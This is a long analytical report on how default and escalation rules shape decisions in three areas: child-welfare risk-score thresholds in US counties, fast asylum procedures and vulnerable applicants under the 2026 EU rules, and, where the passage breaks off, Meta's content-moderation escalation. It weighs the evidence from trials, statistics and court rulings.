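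The two override rates most likely differ because they cover different periods. A paper published in 2018 can cover only the tool's early use, while the 61 percent is an average over two years. If staff overrode 25 percent of defaults in the first of those years and 53 percent in the second, the average override rate would be 39 percent, assuming equal numbers of reports. The county may also have counted differently. The lower override rate refers to scores of 18 or higher, whereas the 2019 summary puts the default at scores above 18. Staff could also order a "field screen", a home visit to decide whether a full investigation was needed, and the county may have counted these visits differently in the two rates. Neither rate describes the rules in force since October 2019. The county has said only that supervisors override those rules "regularly".

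Whether a high override rate is bad depends on which cases the staff close. The invented office refers 650 cases a month, of which 160 are vulnerable. If its staff overrode 39 percent of these referrals, they would close about 254. If they chose at random, about 62 of those would be vulnerable. Under the office's 5 percent rule, the overrides are worthwhile only if no more than 12 of the 254 are vulnerable. Staff could do that well only if they knew something the score did not reflect, such as what the caller had just told them. To find out whether its staff do that well, an agency would have to follow the families whose default it overrode.

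Even with many overrides, the high-risk default changes decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 20,000 children reported in the 17 months from late October 2019 with about 31,000 reported before the county had any tool. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, and nearly all of the increase came from families under the default. The later period included the first year of COVID-19, and the county had also changed other policies, so the researchers could not fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of the pandemic and those changes.

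One of those other changes shows why before-and-after comparisons need care. Before the tool, staff had to make a field visit whenever a household included a child under 7. The county lowered that age to 4 when it introduced the tool. An earlier evaluation by Stanford University found a slight increase afterward in new reports about children aged 4 to 6 whose first report the county had screened out. That increase may have come from the age change rather than the tool.

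### Children just above and just below the threshold

The threshold study by Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey largely avoids this problem because it compares families under the same policies. Children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care, and these benefits were consistent across sex, race and age. The researchers attribute the health improvements to the investigation itself, rather than to removal from home or a parent's contact with the criminal justice system.

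Staff can override the default and can investigate families below the line, so crossing it changes only some decisions. Suppose they investigate 50 percent of families just below the line and 61 percent of those just above it. The default then changes the decision for 11 families in 100, and any difference in injuries has to come mainly from those 11. Staff would have closed these families' reports if there were no default, but were not confident enough to override it. The study is strong evidence that investigating such families helps their children in the short run, but it doesn't show that investigation would help the families whom supervisors exempted.

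The increase in preventive care is harder to interpret. An investigator who finds that a child has missed a check-up may tell the parents to book one. The check-up is a benefit, but it can appear in the data even if the child is no safer.

### A trial in which workers only saw a score

The Colorado tool that Grimon and Mills tested has no default. The teams discussed each case and had to agree on a decision. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The system randomly assigned each household to the group with or without a score the first time it came up, and kept it there if it was reported again. Teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

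The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. Their index combined six kinds of admission or visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and cases involving drugs or alcohol. They excluded visits in the first 30 days after the report so that medical checks prompted by an investigation would not be counted as harm.

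The index was 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely children differ from one another) lower in the group with the score. The index for children the agency placed in foster care during the trial was 0.46 standard deviations higher than for other children, so the improvement was about a ninth of that gap. Injury admissions fell 21 percent, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. The 21 percent figure comes from the February 2026 version of the paper and replaces the 29 percent in earlier versions.

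The evidence for the 21 percent difference is only suggestive. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. The result for the whole index is somewhat stronger, at about 5 in 100, but the researchers had specified only its six components in advance, not how to combine them. The change was clearest among the worst-off children. The share of children in the top 1 percent of the index fell from 1.5 percent without the score to about 0.6 percent with it, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance either.

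Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, so the benefit must have come from making better choices about which families to investigate. Among children whose reports the teams closed without investigation, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score, which suggests that they had become better at recognising who did not need an investigation. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, also found an injury on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the group with the score, compared with 6 percent in the other group.

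### The Northampton trial

The other randomised trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records and kept their discretion, as the Colorado teams had. The children with the highest scores received more services and were placed in foster care more often, with little change for the others. There were fewer new reports of maltreatment afterwards.

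Workers in the Northampton trial shifted their attention towards high-scoring children. Teams in the Colorado trial did not, and mainly chose better among families with similar scores. An agency that shows its staff a score can't assume they will respond in either way.

The trials also used different measures of success. A new report is a weaker sign of harm than a hospital visit, because it depends on someone noticing and calling. In the Colorado trial, new reports fell by only 5 percent, which could easily be chance. Police reports fell by about 12.5 percent and school staff reports rose by about 8 percent, but those changes could also be chance. In Northampton, some of the fall in new reports may have come from the extra foster-care placements, since nobody can report parents for neglecting a child who no longer lives with them. But families who receive services see more professionals,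 who might report them.

### Whether a default adds anything once workers see the score

The threshold study suggests that a default can protect children, but Grimon and Mills estimate that a mandatory threshold would have added little in Colorado. These findings seem to conflict, and an agency that already shows its workers a score needs to know which one applies.

Grimon and Mills calculated how much harm children at each score suffered after teams closed their reports, with and without the tool. A mandatory threshold would add investigations from the top of the scale down, so it would reach the children scoring 20 first. Among children with that score whose reports were closed, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when teams had no score, but only 0.1 above it when they did. A rule requiring an investigation at 20 would therefore have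 reached many badly harmed children in the group without the tool, but far fewer in the group with it.

This calculation has two weaknesses. First, it is imprecise. The tool's estimated effect on these children is 0.46 standard deviations, with about a 7 percent probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large. Second, it measures how much harm remained (risk), not how much an investigation would have prevented (gain). There is still harm to prevent when the harm index is near the average, since the control group averaged about one urgent hospital visit for every two children. If investigations work unusually well for some high-scoring families, a mandatory rule could help them even though their average harm is unremarkable.

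The researchers also estimated what would happen if the score alone determined which 30 percent of children were investigated. They favoured the score by assuming that any child workers had investigated, but who would not have been selected by score, would have been just as well off without an investigation. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers who had the score did slightly better than the score alone, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

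The two studies conflict partly because they concern different rules. Allegheny's default allows overrides, so supervisors can still close a report when they have reason to think a visit would achieve nothing. The Colorado estimate assumes a rule that would force the teams to investigate families they had chosen to leave alone. A default could help the families whom staff are unsure about, and a strict mandate could still add little beyond that.

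But some of the conflict between the Colorado trial and the threshold study remains. Allegheny's screeners also see a score, and it is usually high for families just below the threshold. If seeing the score were enough, the default should have made little difference to children just above the threshold. Local practice may explain why it mattered. In Colorado, about five people discussed each report, whereas in Allegheny a screener makes a recommendation to a supervisor. The studies also cover different periods, since the threshold study covers the two months after a report and half of that time falls within the 30 days that the Colorado trial left out.

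The evidence therefore supports a default that staff can override more than a mandatory threshold, though the case for a default is weaker where a team already discusses every score. An agency can check whether a default might help by tracking the high-scoring children whose reports it closes. If they later suffer much more harm than average, as in Colorado without the tool, its staff are missing children whom a default might have reached.

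### Racial disparities

Critics have long worried that a model trained on past decisions will repeat the bias in them. In the most detailed test, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) analysed 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019 and compared the gap between reports involving Black and White children before and after the tool was introduced.

Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. After it was introduced, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. When the researchers accounted for the risk score, the type of allegation and other differences between reports, the initial gap was 6.4 points, and it narrowed by 3.1. The change was largest among families scoring 18 to 20, where the gap narrowed by 6.0 points from 9.2, or 65 percent. The county's 2024 summary gives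 83 percent for the highest-risk families, but it relied on an earlier draft.

The gap seems to have narrowed both because the agency investigated fewer Black families and because it investigated more White ones. Overall, the investigation rate for reports involving Black children fell by about 4 points, while the rate for reports involving White children barely changed. But among the highest scores, investigations generally rose, and rose more for White families, so a Black family with a high score did not necessarily face less scrutiny than before.

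The overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then partly returned. The reduction lasted only among the highest-scoring families, most of whom fall under the default. This suggests that the default did more to reduce the gap than the score alone did.

The racial gap in removals narrowed too. Before the tool, reports involving a Black child were more likely to be followed by a foster care placement within three months. The researchers compared neglect reports with abuse reports, which the county investigates regardless of score, and estimated that the tool reduced this gap by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. That estimate is only marginally significant.

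The researchers also counted two kinds of apparent error. They treated a closed report as a missed case if any child on it entered foster care within six months. They treated an investigation as needless if no child entered foster care within six months or, in a separate count, if the investigator did not confirm any allegation. The table gives each count as a share of all neglect reports.

| What happened | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
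|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report closed, child later entered foster care | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigation, no child entered foster care | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigation, no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every figure improved for both groups. But apparent missed cases fell partly because a report can no longer count as closed once staff investigate the family, even if the investigation achieves nothing and the child still enters foster care. Among the highest-scoring families, investigations that did not lead to foster care became more common, as expected when the default sends more of these families for investigation.

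Both kinds of error also remained more common for Black families. The share of reports that staff closed and that were followed by a removal was still more than twice as high for these families. Screeners may miss more Black children in danger, or investigators and judges may remove Black children more readily, but these figures don't show which.

Other studies mostly found that the tools did not widen racial gaps, but their evidence that the gaps shrank is weaker. Baron and colleagues found no sign that the score widened disparities in Northampton. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that some longer-term gaps narrowed and others widened. Grimon and Mills found that teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and that this difference largely disappeared when teams had the score. But only 170 children in the trial were Black,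 and some groups in that comparison had as few as 23 children. Grimon and Mills also found smaller gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from no change. Earlier versions of their paper reported a highly significant joint result for these gaps, which they have since traced to an error in their use of statistical software.

### Removal as a proxy for harm

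Disparity studies compare a tool with the human decisions it replaced, but critics also object to what the tool predicts. An agency and a judge decide whether to remove a child, so a model that predicts removals is trained on records of which families the system has separated in the past. Those records omit abused children whom nobody reported. If courts remove poor or Black children more readily than other children in equal danger, the model will overestimate the risk in those families. Leaving race out does not prevent this, because other records can carry the same information.

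There is evidence that removal decisions are racially biased. The 2026 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues cites research from Michigan in which reports involving Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than reports involving White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that difference, so most of it arose elsewhere in the system. A model that predicts removals learns from the result of decisions made throughout the system.

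The test for bias has the same weakness. To find out whether disparities were justified, Rittenhouse and her co-authors compared Black and White children with the same potential for future maltreatment, measured by whether a child who stayed at home entered foster care within six months. On this measure, the unjustified gap in investigations fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. They got similar results when they used future investigations instead, but foster care placements and investigations are both decisions by the agency.

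The developers' defence is that removal is one of the firmest signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. Hospital data partly support this. In the Colorado control group, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment, and the pattern held across racial groups, sexes and income levels. The score therefore predicts something other than the agency's own behaviour, but this doesn't show that a score of 18 means the same danger for a poor family as for a rich one.

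A score can also influence the outcome it predicts. In Northampton, access to the score increased foster-care placements among the children with the highest scores. If a county later retrains its model on such placements, they will seem to confirm the earlier predictions, even if some of the removals were unnecessary. Allegheny reduces this danger by hiding the score from investigators and caseworkers. But a high score still makes an investigation more likely, and a court can remove a child only after the family has come to the agency's attention.

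A related objection is that the model has more information about poor families, because its data comes from the public systems they depend on. A parent who gets drug treatment from a public clinic may leave a record that a parent at a private clinic does not. The campaign group NCCPR argues in *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2018) that Facebook users at least chose to upload their data, while poor people in Pittsburgh have no choice about giving up theirs, and that the county can use it in deciding whether to take their children.

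Some of the extra risk that the model assigns to poor families may be real. The 2026 disparity study cites research suggesting that poverty itself causes maltreatment. But if it does, money might protect some children better than an investigation would. Some participants in seven discussion groups described in the county's 2024 summary argued that the money spent on predictive models would be better given to families.

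The strongest evidence for the critics comes from the Colorado trial. Grimon and Mills estimated that if the score alone had chosen whom to investigate, the agency would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own. They also estimated that these children would have suffered no less harm than when workers used the score with discretion. The concern about poor families therefore applies most strongly to agencies that follow the score closely, as a default encourages them to do.

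In a 2023 audit, auditors led by the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the Allegheny developers' technical choices, such as which records to include, are also policy choices. For example, showing only the highest score in a household may help a screener notice the child in most danger. But it also makes a large family more likely to cross the threshold than a small one with similar problems, and measuring accuracy cannot determine whether that is fair.

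Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using its screening algorithm in 2022 over concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and California abandoned plans for one partly for the same reason. These decisions show that an agency may be unable to keep a tool that the public distrusts. They are not evidence that either tool increased disparities, and the results from Allegheny can't show that Oregon's tool would have reduced them, because Allegheny used a different one.

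### Who evaluated the tools

Several of the main studies involve people who built or run the tools being assessed. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein built the Allegheny tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consulting company. They disclose this in the 2026 disparity study. Vaithianathan also co-wrote *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), which uses a technical constraint in a large county's computer system to study what happens when access to a score varies.

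Vaithianathan and colleagues, not Grimon and Mills, built the Colorado tool, but the trial belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Vaithianathan's research centre also supplied the scores and the record of which households were in each group. Grimon and Mills used outside hospital records and registered the trial in advance, which gives some protection against a conflict of interest. They also adjusted their analysis for a coding error by the implementing partner that affected the random assignment of a small share of the children.

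Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince work at Stanford and did not help develop the tool, but Allegheny County commissioned their evaluations. The county's own summaries come from the agency that runs the tool, and the 2024 summary described the concerns of parents and others in the discussion groups as apparently unjustified. The county's list of the team that built the Allegheny tool includes no one who wrote the threshold study or the Northampton trial paper, although Rittenhouse also wrote the disparity study with two people on that list. The disparity findings most need an independent repeat, because two of the tool's builders co-wrote the study and it judges many of the tool's errors by the same outcome that the tool predicts.

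## Taking vulnerable applicants out of fast asylum procedures

In Allegheny County, a high score sends a family to an investigator by default. Under EU rules that have applied since June 12, 2026, many asylum applicants go into a fast procedure by default, often just because of their nationality. A vulnerable applicant usually leaves it only if someone notices that she needs support and decides that the procedure is too short to provide it.

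An applicant who leaves the fast procedure gets more time but may still face the same caseworker rather than a specialist, so leaving it is not quite a referral.

### From arrival to decision

People who enter irregularly, arrive after a rescue at sea or ask for asylum during a border check first go through screening, which lasts up to seven days, or three for someone already inside the country, according to PICUM's *Analysis of the Screening Regulation* (2024). Trained staff check for signs that a person may be vulnerable or a victim of torture, and may ask medical staff or outside organisations to help. They record the result on a form, and the person can point out mistakes before the form goes to the next authority.

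Under the screening regulation, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), screening ends when the time limit expires, even if staff have not finished the checks. The next official therefore needs to know whether a blank on the form means that staff found no vulnerability or did not check for one. Someone who arrived on a valid visa may never go through screening.

The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation, available on EUR-Lex, sets out the later steps. A person applies by telling an official that she wants protection. The authorities normally have five days to register the application. When they register it, they must record any first indications that she needs "special procedural guarantees", meaning support that lets her exercise her rights and meet her obligations. The indications may come from visible signs, her statements or behaviour, or documents. She then has up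 to 21 days to lodge the application, which includes handing over her evidence.

Meanwhile, the authorities carry out an **individual assessment** of her needs. They have 30 days, and the EU asylum agency's *Practical Guide on the Accelerated Examination Procedure* (EUAA, 2026) counts these from the day she made the application. With her consent, they may send her to a doctor or psychologist, and people who may have suffered torture, rape or other serious violence have priority. If a need becomes apparent later, the authorities must review the assessment.

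The assessment is supposed to continue after lodging, but these time limits can leave little or no time for that. If registration takes five days and lodging another 21, only four days remain. If an applicant applied on the first day of a seven-day screening, lodging could come as late as day 33, after the assessment was due.

The **accelerated procedure** must end within three months of the application being lodged. The regular limit is six months, which can be extended by up to six more for complex cases or when unusually many people apply. Both procedures require a full examination of the individual claim. But an applicant rejected in the accelerated procedure has only 5 to 10 days to appeal, depending on the country, and no automatic right to stay while the court considers the appeal, so she has to ask the court for permission. If she asks in time, the state can't remove her until the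 court has ruled on that request, except in some repeat applications.

### Entry by nationality

The regulation lists ten grounds for acceleration. Some concern the applicant's conduct, such as destroying a passport in bad faith. Under another, citizens of a country go into the accelerated procedure if EU asylum offices granted international protection in 20 percent or less of first decisions on that nationality, according to the latest yearly data, unless an exception applies.

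The first list under this rule, Eurostat's *Countries of citizenship with an asylum recognition rate for international protection* (2026), uses decisions from 2025. It includes Bangladesh, with a recognition rate of 3.1 percent, Morocco with 4.5, Türkiye with 11.7 and Iraq with 18.4. ECRE's *Asylum statistics and the need for protection in Europe* (2026), a factsheet from a network of refugee organisations critical of the reform, reports that the list covers 118 countries, whose citizens made up 55 percent of applicants in 2025.

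Eighteen entries had no decisions in 2025, and another 23 had fewer than 30. Few people apply from places such as Monaco and Tuvalu, so the lack of data matters less than the differences that an average can hide within a large group.

Suppose 1,000 people from one country apply for asylum. One hundred belong to a persecuted minority, and 75 of them receive protection. So do 45 of the other 900. The overall protection rate is 12 percent, so the rule accelerates every case, including those of the minority, whose rate is 75 percent.

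The regulation makes an exception for applicants from groups whose needs the average does not represent. The EUAA gives the examples of ethnic and religious minorities, LGBT people, human rights activists and people from a particular region. Apart from age and gender, the Eurostat figures do not identify such groups, so asylum offices have to find them using other information about the country. An officer also has to know that the applicant belongs to the group, and a gay man from Morocco, for example, may not yet be able to tell a stranger that he is gay.

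Offices must also stop using the 20 percent ground if conditions in the country have changed significantly since Eurostat published the data, for example after a coup or the outbreak of war. This partly addresses the problem of relying on outdated files, but someone has to recognise the change and act on it.

Offices must also consider large differences between first and final decisions, though the regulation does not define "large". ECRE found that 26 percent of appeal decisions in 2025 granted some form of protection, with 82 percent in Italy and 23 percent in France. These percentages cover only the appeals that courts decided, so they don't show that a quarter of all rejections were wrong. They also include national humanitarian status, which does not count toward the 20 percent rule.

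If humanitarian status is included, 37 percent of first decisions on Iraqis in 2025 granted protection. Without it, the figure is 18.4 percent, which puts Iraq on the list. Among countries that made at least 500 decisions on Iraqis, the protection rate ranged from 0 to 86 percent, so an EU average partly reflects where Iraqis applied.

Even an accurate recognition rate measures how often claims succeed, not how many applicants are vulnerable. About one in nine Turkish applicants received international protection in 2025, but some of those who did not may also have needed support to take part in the procedure.

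Some of the other grounds can apply to people because they are vulnerable. Trauma can lead an applicant to give a clearly inconsistent account, withhold information or apply late, and any of these can put her in the accelerated procedure. The regulation excuses a late application if there was a good reason for it, and the EUAA gives trafficking and mental illness as examples. The ground for inconsistent accounts has no similar exception, so a caseworker who doesn't recognise trauma may treat a symptom of it as a reason to accelerate the case.

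### When the fast procedure has to stop

Under Article 21 of the regulation, the asylum office must stop the accelerated procedure, or not start it, if the office considers that the applicant cannot get the support she needs within that procedure. The office must pay particular attention to victims of torture, rape and other serious violence, but a history of torture is not enough on its own to remove an applicant from the accelerated procedure.

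The test is whether the office can provide the support a person needs in the time available. Suppose two torture survivors apply. One needs a female interviewer and three short interviews instead of a long one. The office can arrange this within two weeks, so she stays in the accelerated procedure. The other cannot talk about what happened, and her psychologist recommends three months of treatment before any interview. The accelerated procedure is too short for that, even with more staff, so the office has to move her to the regular procedure. The EUAA lists extra preparation time and treatment before an interview as needs that may be incompatible with acceleration.

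A similar test applies in the border procedure, which is for people who do not yet have permission to enter the country and normally lasts at most 12 weeks, including any appeal. In this procedure, the support must be available where the applicant has to stay. Medical reasons, including mental health, can also end the border procedure.

A category test would depend only on whether the person belongs to a listed group. According to JRS Romania's *Special procedural guarantees* (2026), Romanian law used such a test shortly before the new rules took effect. People with special needs could enter the accelerated or border procedure only if they threatened national security or public order. Before the reform, two approaches were common in border procedures. European Migration Network's *Currently applicable asylum procedures at the border* (2026) counted six countries that exempted some categories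 of vulnerable people and six that exempted people with special needs only if the procedure could not accommodate them.

A category test is a fixed rule, so a lawyer can easily show that an office broke it. But it may force a survivor who is ready to speak and wants a quick answer to wait for months. The support test avoids this by looking at what each person needs, but it relies on the asylum office to judge its own capacity. An office under pressure to meet targets has a reason to decide that a sympathetic interviewer and a few breaks are enough.

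The applicant has little chance to correct that judgment in time. She can challenge the use of the accelerated procedure only when she appeals against the decision on her claim, and by then she has already been interviewed. The EUAA advises offices to explain in that decision how they met her needs, which gives a court something to check.

The new regulation also leaves less room for a general exemption like Romania's. It requires authorities to accelerate a case when one of the ten grounds applies, unless the case falls under an exception, and vulnerability alone is not one.

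Claims can also leave the fast procedure if their facts or legal issues are too complex to examine quickly. Some cases qualify on grounds of both complexity and vulnerability. A torture survivor, for example, may need time to recover, and the office may need time to get a medical report on her scars. The office must stop the fast procedure if it finds that it can't provide the support, but it can choose whether to move a complex case. The EUAA goes further than the law by recommending the regular procedure whenever a fast examination could lead to an incorrect or incomplete assessment.

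Leaving the accelerated procedure usually restores the right to stay during an appeal, because that right depends on which procedure applies when the office decides the claim. It may not restore a longer time to appeal. The EUAA reads the limit of 5 to 10 days as applying whenever one of the ten grounds is present, even if the office examined the claim in the regular procedure. A survivor from a country on the 20 percent list could therefore have their claim examined over six months and still have only five days to appeal.

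### Children travelling alone

Unaccompanied children are not exempt from acceleration, but fewer grounds apply to them. The office may accelerate a child's case if the child:

- comes from a country that counts as safe;
- is a danger to security or public order;
- has made a repeat application;
- intentionally misled the authorities or destroyed identity documents in bad faith; or
- has a nationality covered by the 20 percent rule.

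An unconvincing account or a late application is not enough. In the border procedure, only the security ground applies.

The authorities must appoint a representative for the child within 15 working days of the application, and each representative may normally represent no more than 30 children. An appointment that takes the full three weeks can use up much of the time for preparing the child's case.

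If officials doubt that an applicant is under 18, they may order an age assessment, but it can't be based solely on appearance or behaviour. Qualified professionals first consider several kinds of evidence, including the person's psychological and social development. A medical examination is a last resort. If its result is inconclusive, or gives an age range that extends below 18, the state must treat the applicant as a child.

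While an applicant's age is being assessed, the EUAA recommends either waiting for the result or using the accelerated procedure only on a ground that applies to both adults and children. A Moroccan who says he is 17 could enter the accelerated procedure under the 20 percent rule, which applies at any age. An applicant whose only ground for acceleration is a late application should stay in the regular procedure until the office knows that he is an adult. Both should have a representative at any interview held during the assessment, so that the interview remains valid if the applicant turns out to be a child.

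### A survivor identified on day 25

Suppose a woman makes, registers and lodges her application on the same day, which the regulation allows. Nobody records any sign of vulnerability, and a caseworker interviews her on day 15. On day 25 she tells a nurse at her reception centre that soldiers tortured her. The table counts three months as 90 days.

| Day | Event | Days left in the accelerated procedure |
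|---|---|---|
| 0 | She lodges her application | 90 |
| 15 | A caseworker interviews her | 75 |
| 25 | She tells a nurse about the torture | 65 |
| 30 | The assessment of her needs is due | 60 |
| 90 | The decision is due | 0 |

The office now has to work out how the lack of support affected the steps she has already taken. Under the EUAA guide, it can hold an additional interview, extend deadlines, or treat earlier steps as void and repeat them with support, depending on national rules. It may also have to move her to the regular procedure. It would probably need to repeat the interview but would have little reason to take her fingerprints again.

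If a doctor can see her on day 40 and report by day 55, a trained interviewer could question her again on day 65. That leaves 25 days for the decision, which is tight but possible. If a psychologist instead recommends eight weeks of treatment starting on day 30, the interview can't take place before day 86. That leaves four days, which is not enough to examine the new evidence and write a decision, so the accelerated procedure has to stop.

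The six-month limit of the regular procedure also runs from the day she lodged her application, so moving her does not restart it. The decision is due around day 180, which is 94 days after the new interview. The office can extend this limit if her case is complex.

The office must also decide what to do with the first transcript. If it stays on the file without explanation, the next caseworker may compare the two interviews and conclude that she invented the torture after the first one went badly. A note that the first interview took place without the support she needed would help prevent this. Voiding that interview would protect her more, but might discard details that help her case.

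### How countries have applied the safeguards

The best evidence on practice comes mainly from before June 2026, when an older EU directive applied. It shows that cases can go wrong even after someone has identified an applicant's vulnerability.

In 2025, the organisation that gives legal help to many asylum applicants in Portugal regularly told the authorities about vulnerable people. These reports "almost invariably received no follow-up", according to the Portuguese Refugee Council's *Special procedural guarantees* (2026). The asylum agency had no specially trained unit for such cases and generally provided special support only when the need was obvious, as with pregnancy or serious illness. If it accepted that someone was too unwell to continue, it suspended the case under general administrative rules instead of postponing the interview or moving the person to the regular procedure. Some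 suspensions lasted several months, although the legal limit for the accelerated procedure was 30 working days.

A suspension gives an applicant time, but without support she may be no better able to speak when it ends. The council does not say how many cases it flagged, and as an advocate for applicants it may remember failures more than successes. But it was well placed to know whether anyone answered its reports.

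Portuguese courts have been inconsistent. In 2018 a Lisbon court ruled that the epilepsy and depression of an applicant who had received no special support did not matter, because torture or similar violence in his home country had not caused them. In 2021 a higher court found that a daughter's health should have kept her parent's case out of the accelerated procedure. The 2018 court confused the cause of a need with the need itself. Someone who can't follow an interview because of epilepsy has the same difficulty whatever caused the illness.

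Romania's category test should have prevented such disputes, but it still depended on officials identifying vulnerable applicants. Most applicants assisted by the Romanian National Council for Refugees in 2025 told it that the authorities had met their needs, but some torture victims and LGBT applicants said that officials had identified them too late. JRS Romania reports that in 2022 the authorities put an HIV-positive woman through the accelerated procedure and a court rejected her appeal. It knows of no similar case since 2023.

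On paper, Belgium has the most systematic arrangements of the three. The CGRS checks every file for special needs, using a questionnaire, the applicant's statements, medical documents and advice from the reception centre. It can provide a specially trained officer, shorten the interview or split it into several. If information arrives late, the office considers how it affects the reliability of what the applicant has already said, but in principle it does not start a new procedure. Applicants cannot appeal against the assessment of their needs. This is the office's own description of its policy, so it does not show how often the checks succeed.

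Early reports from Germany suggest that the new rules are putting more pressure on these safeguards. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Asylrechtsreform der EU* (2026) reported in September that a majority of cases now go into fast procedures. PRO ASYL's *Abschreckung, Druck und Rechtsverstöße* (2026), a review of the first 100 days by a German refugee rights group, says that officials at airports do not reliably recognise special needs and rush through complex accounts of persecution. PRO ASYL drew on cases it had supported, which are likely to be worse than average, so the review shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often they do.

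Countries will probably continue to differ in how they identify vulnerable applicants and respond to their needs. EUAA's *Operational Standards and Indicators on Vulnerability-related Aspects in the Asylum Procedure* (2025) acknowledges that EU law leaves them considerable discretion in both.

### The case for speed and the problem of late disclosure

Governments want quick decisions on weak claims so that they can return people who have no right to stay, which the regulation gives as a purpose of the border procedure. When the rules took effect, the EU's migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, argued they would give countries more control over who enters and leaves, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU's landmark asylum reform takes effect* (2026). Faster decisions on simple claims can also free staff for harder ones.

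Speed can help vulnerable applicants too, since a refugee with a strong claim doesn't benefit from waiting a year. The regulation lets offices prioritize people who have special needs or whose claims are likely to succeed. Priority moves a case up the queue without shortening the legal time limit or weakening the right to stay during an appeal. An office can therefore decide a vulnerable person's case quickly without using the accelerated procedure.

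The main objection is that people often disclose trauma late. In *Impact of sexual violence on disclosure during Home Office interviews*, Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin (2007) interviewed 27 refugees and asylum seekers in Britain. Most had found it difficult to disclose personal information to officials. Those who had suffered sexual violence reported more difficulty than those who had suffered other violence, and they had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more shame. The sample was small, and the study does not establish how long people need before they can speak, but it suggests that those with the most serious histories may be the least likely to mention them in a first interview.

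Vulnerable applicants can leave a fast procedure only if someone has identified them as vulnerable, and a shorter procedure gives staff fewer chances to do so. This weakens the argument that acceleration is safe because vulnerable people can leave. The duty to review any needs that appear later helps only if the applicant discloses them before the decision, or if a court is willing to consider them afterwards.

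### British detention

Under Britain's Detained Fast Track, the Home Office detained asylum seekers in removal centres while it decided their claims, and rejected applicants had two working days to appeal. In July 2015 the Court of Appeal in London found the appeal rules unlawful because the time limits were too short for a fair hearing in a significant number of cases. Judges could transfer a case out of the fast track, but the court did not think this was enough to make the system fair. The government had suspended the fast track earlier that month.

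The ruling is mainly relevant to transfers out of the fast procedure, because a lawyer without enough time to obtain a medical report for an appeal also can't obtain one for a transfer request. It does not show that three months is too short, since the British appeals took days.

Rule 35, a separate British safeguard, deals with whether a person should stay in detention. A doctor at a removal centre must report any detainee whose health is likely to suffer from detention, who is suspected of having suicidal intentions, or who the doctor is concerned may be a victim of torture. AVID's *Healthcare screening, assessment and monitoring*, part of a handbook for people who visit detainees, also describes healthcare screening as a possible trigger for a review of detention.

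Home Office guidance has required officials to answer a Rule 35 report by the end of the second working day after receiving it. The EU rules have no comparable deadline for acting on a flagged need, and in Portugal the flags mostly went unanswered. Rule 35 also requires only a doctor's concern, not proof of torture. But a report does not guarantee release, because officials weigh the evidence of vulnerability against the reasons for detention. The short deadline has not been enough to make the safeguard work, as the public inquiry into the Brook House removal centre found in 2023 that it had serious failings in practice.

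### Software in asylum offices

Software already helps determine which procedure an applicant enters, mostly by establishing facts other than vulnerability. Officials search EU databases for fingerprints and visas, and the EUAA lists phone searches and language analysis among the ways to establish nationality. An error about nationality can put someone in the accelerated procedure under the 20 percent rule. The EUAA also offers an online tool that lists signs of special needs and suggests support, but staff still have to notice the signs.

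AI summaries of asylum interviews create a different risk, because they can be inaccurate. In a Home Office evaluation published in 2025, a tool that summarised interviews for caseworkers saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9 percent of its summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

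Even an accurate summary could make vulnerable people harder to identify. A torture survivor's transcript may contain long gaps, repeated questions and events in the wrong order. A summary that puts the events in order and leaves out the gaps and repetition could remove the signs that would have led a caseworker to ask for a specialist. An office could test this by giving caseworkers past interviews with known survivors, some as full transcripts and some as summaries, and comparing how many survivors they refer from each format.

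## Escalating posts and reports in content moderation

Unlike asylum caseworkers, who meet every applicant, human reviewers on a large online platform mainly see the posts that software ranks near the top of a queue. The software handles most posts alone, so a reviewer who might have noticed a warning sign may never see the case.

Much of the public evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, partly because an outside body, the Oversight Board, reviews some of Meta's decisions and publishes what went wrong.

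### From a post to the police

A 15-year-old might write on Facebook that she won't be here tomorrow. Meta's software may detect the post, or a friend may report it. *How We Review Content*, by Meta managers King and Gotimer, explains that the software may remove a post that almost certainly breaks the rules. The software puts less certain cases in a queue for human review.

A general reviewer with the relevant language and training then decides whether the post breaks a rule, and can escalate it to specialists. If Meta thinks someone is in imminent danger, it alerts emergency services so they can check on the person. In a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) said it does this whether or not it files a child protection report.

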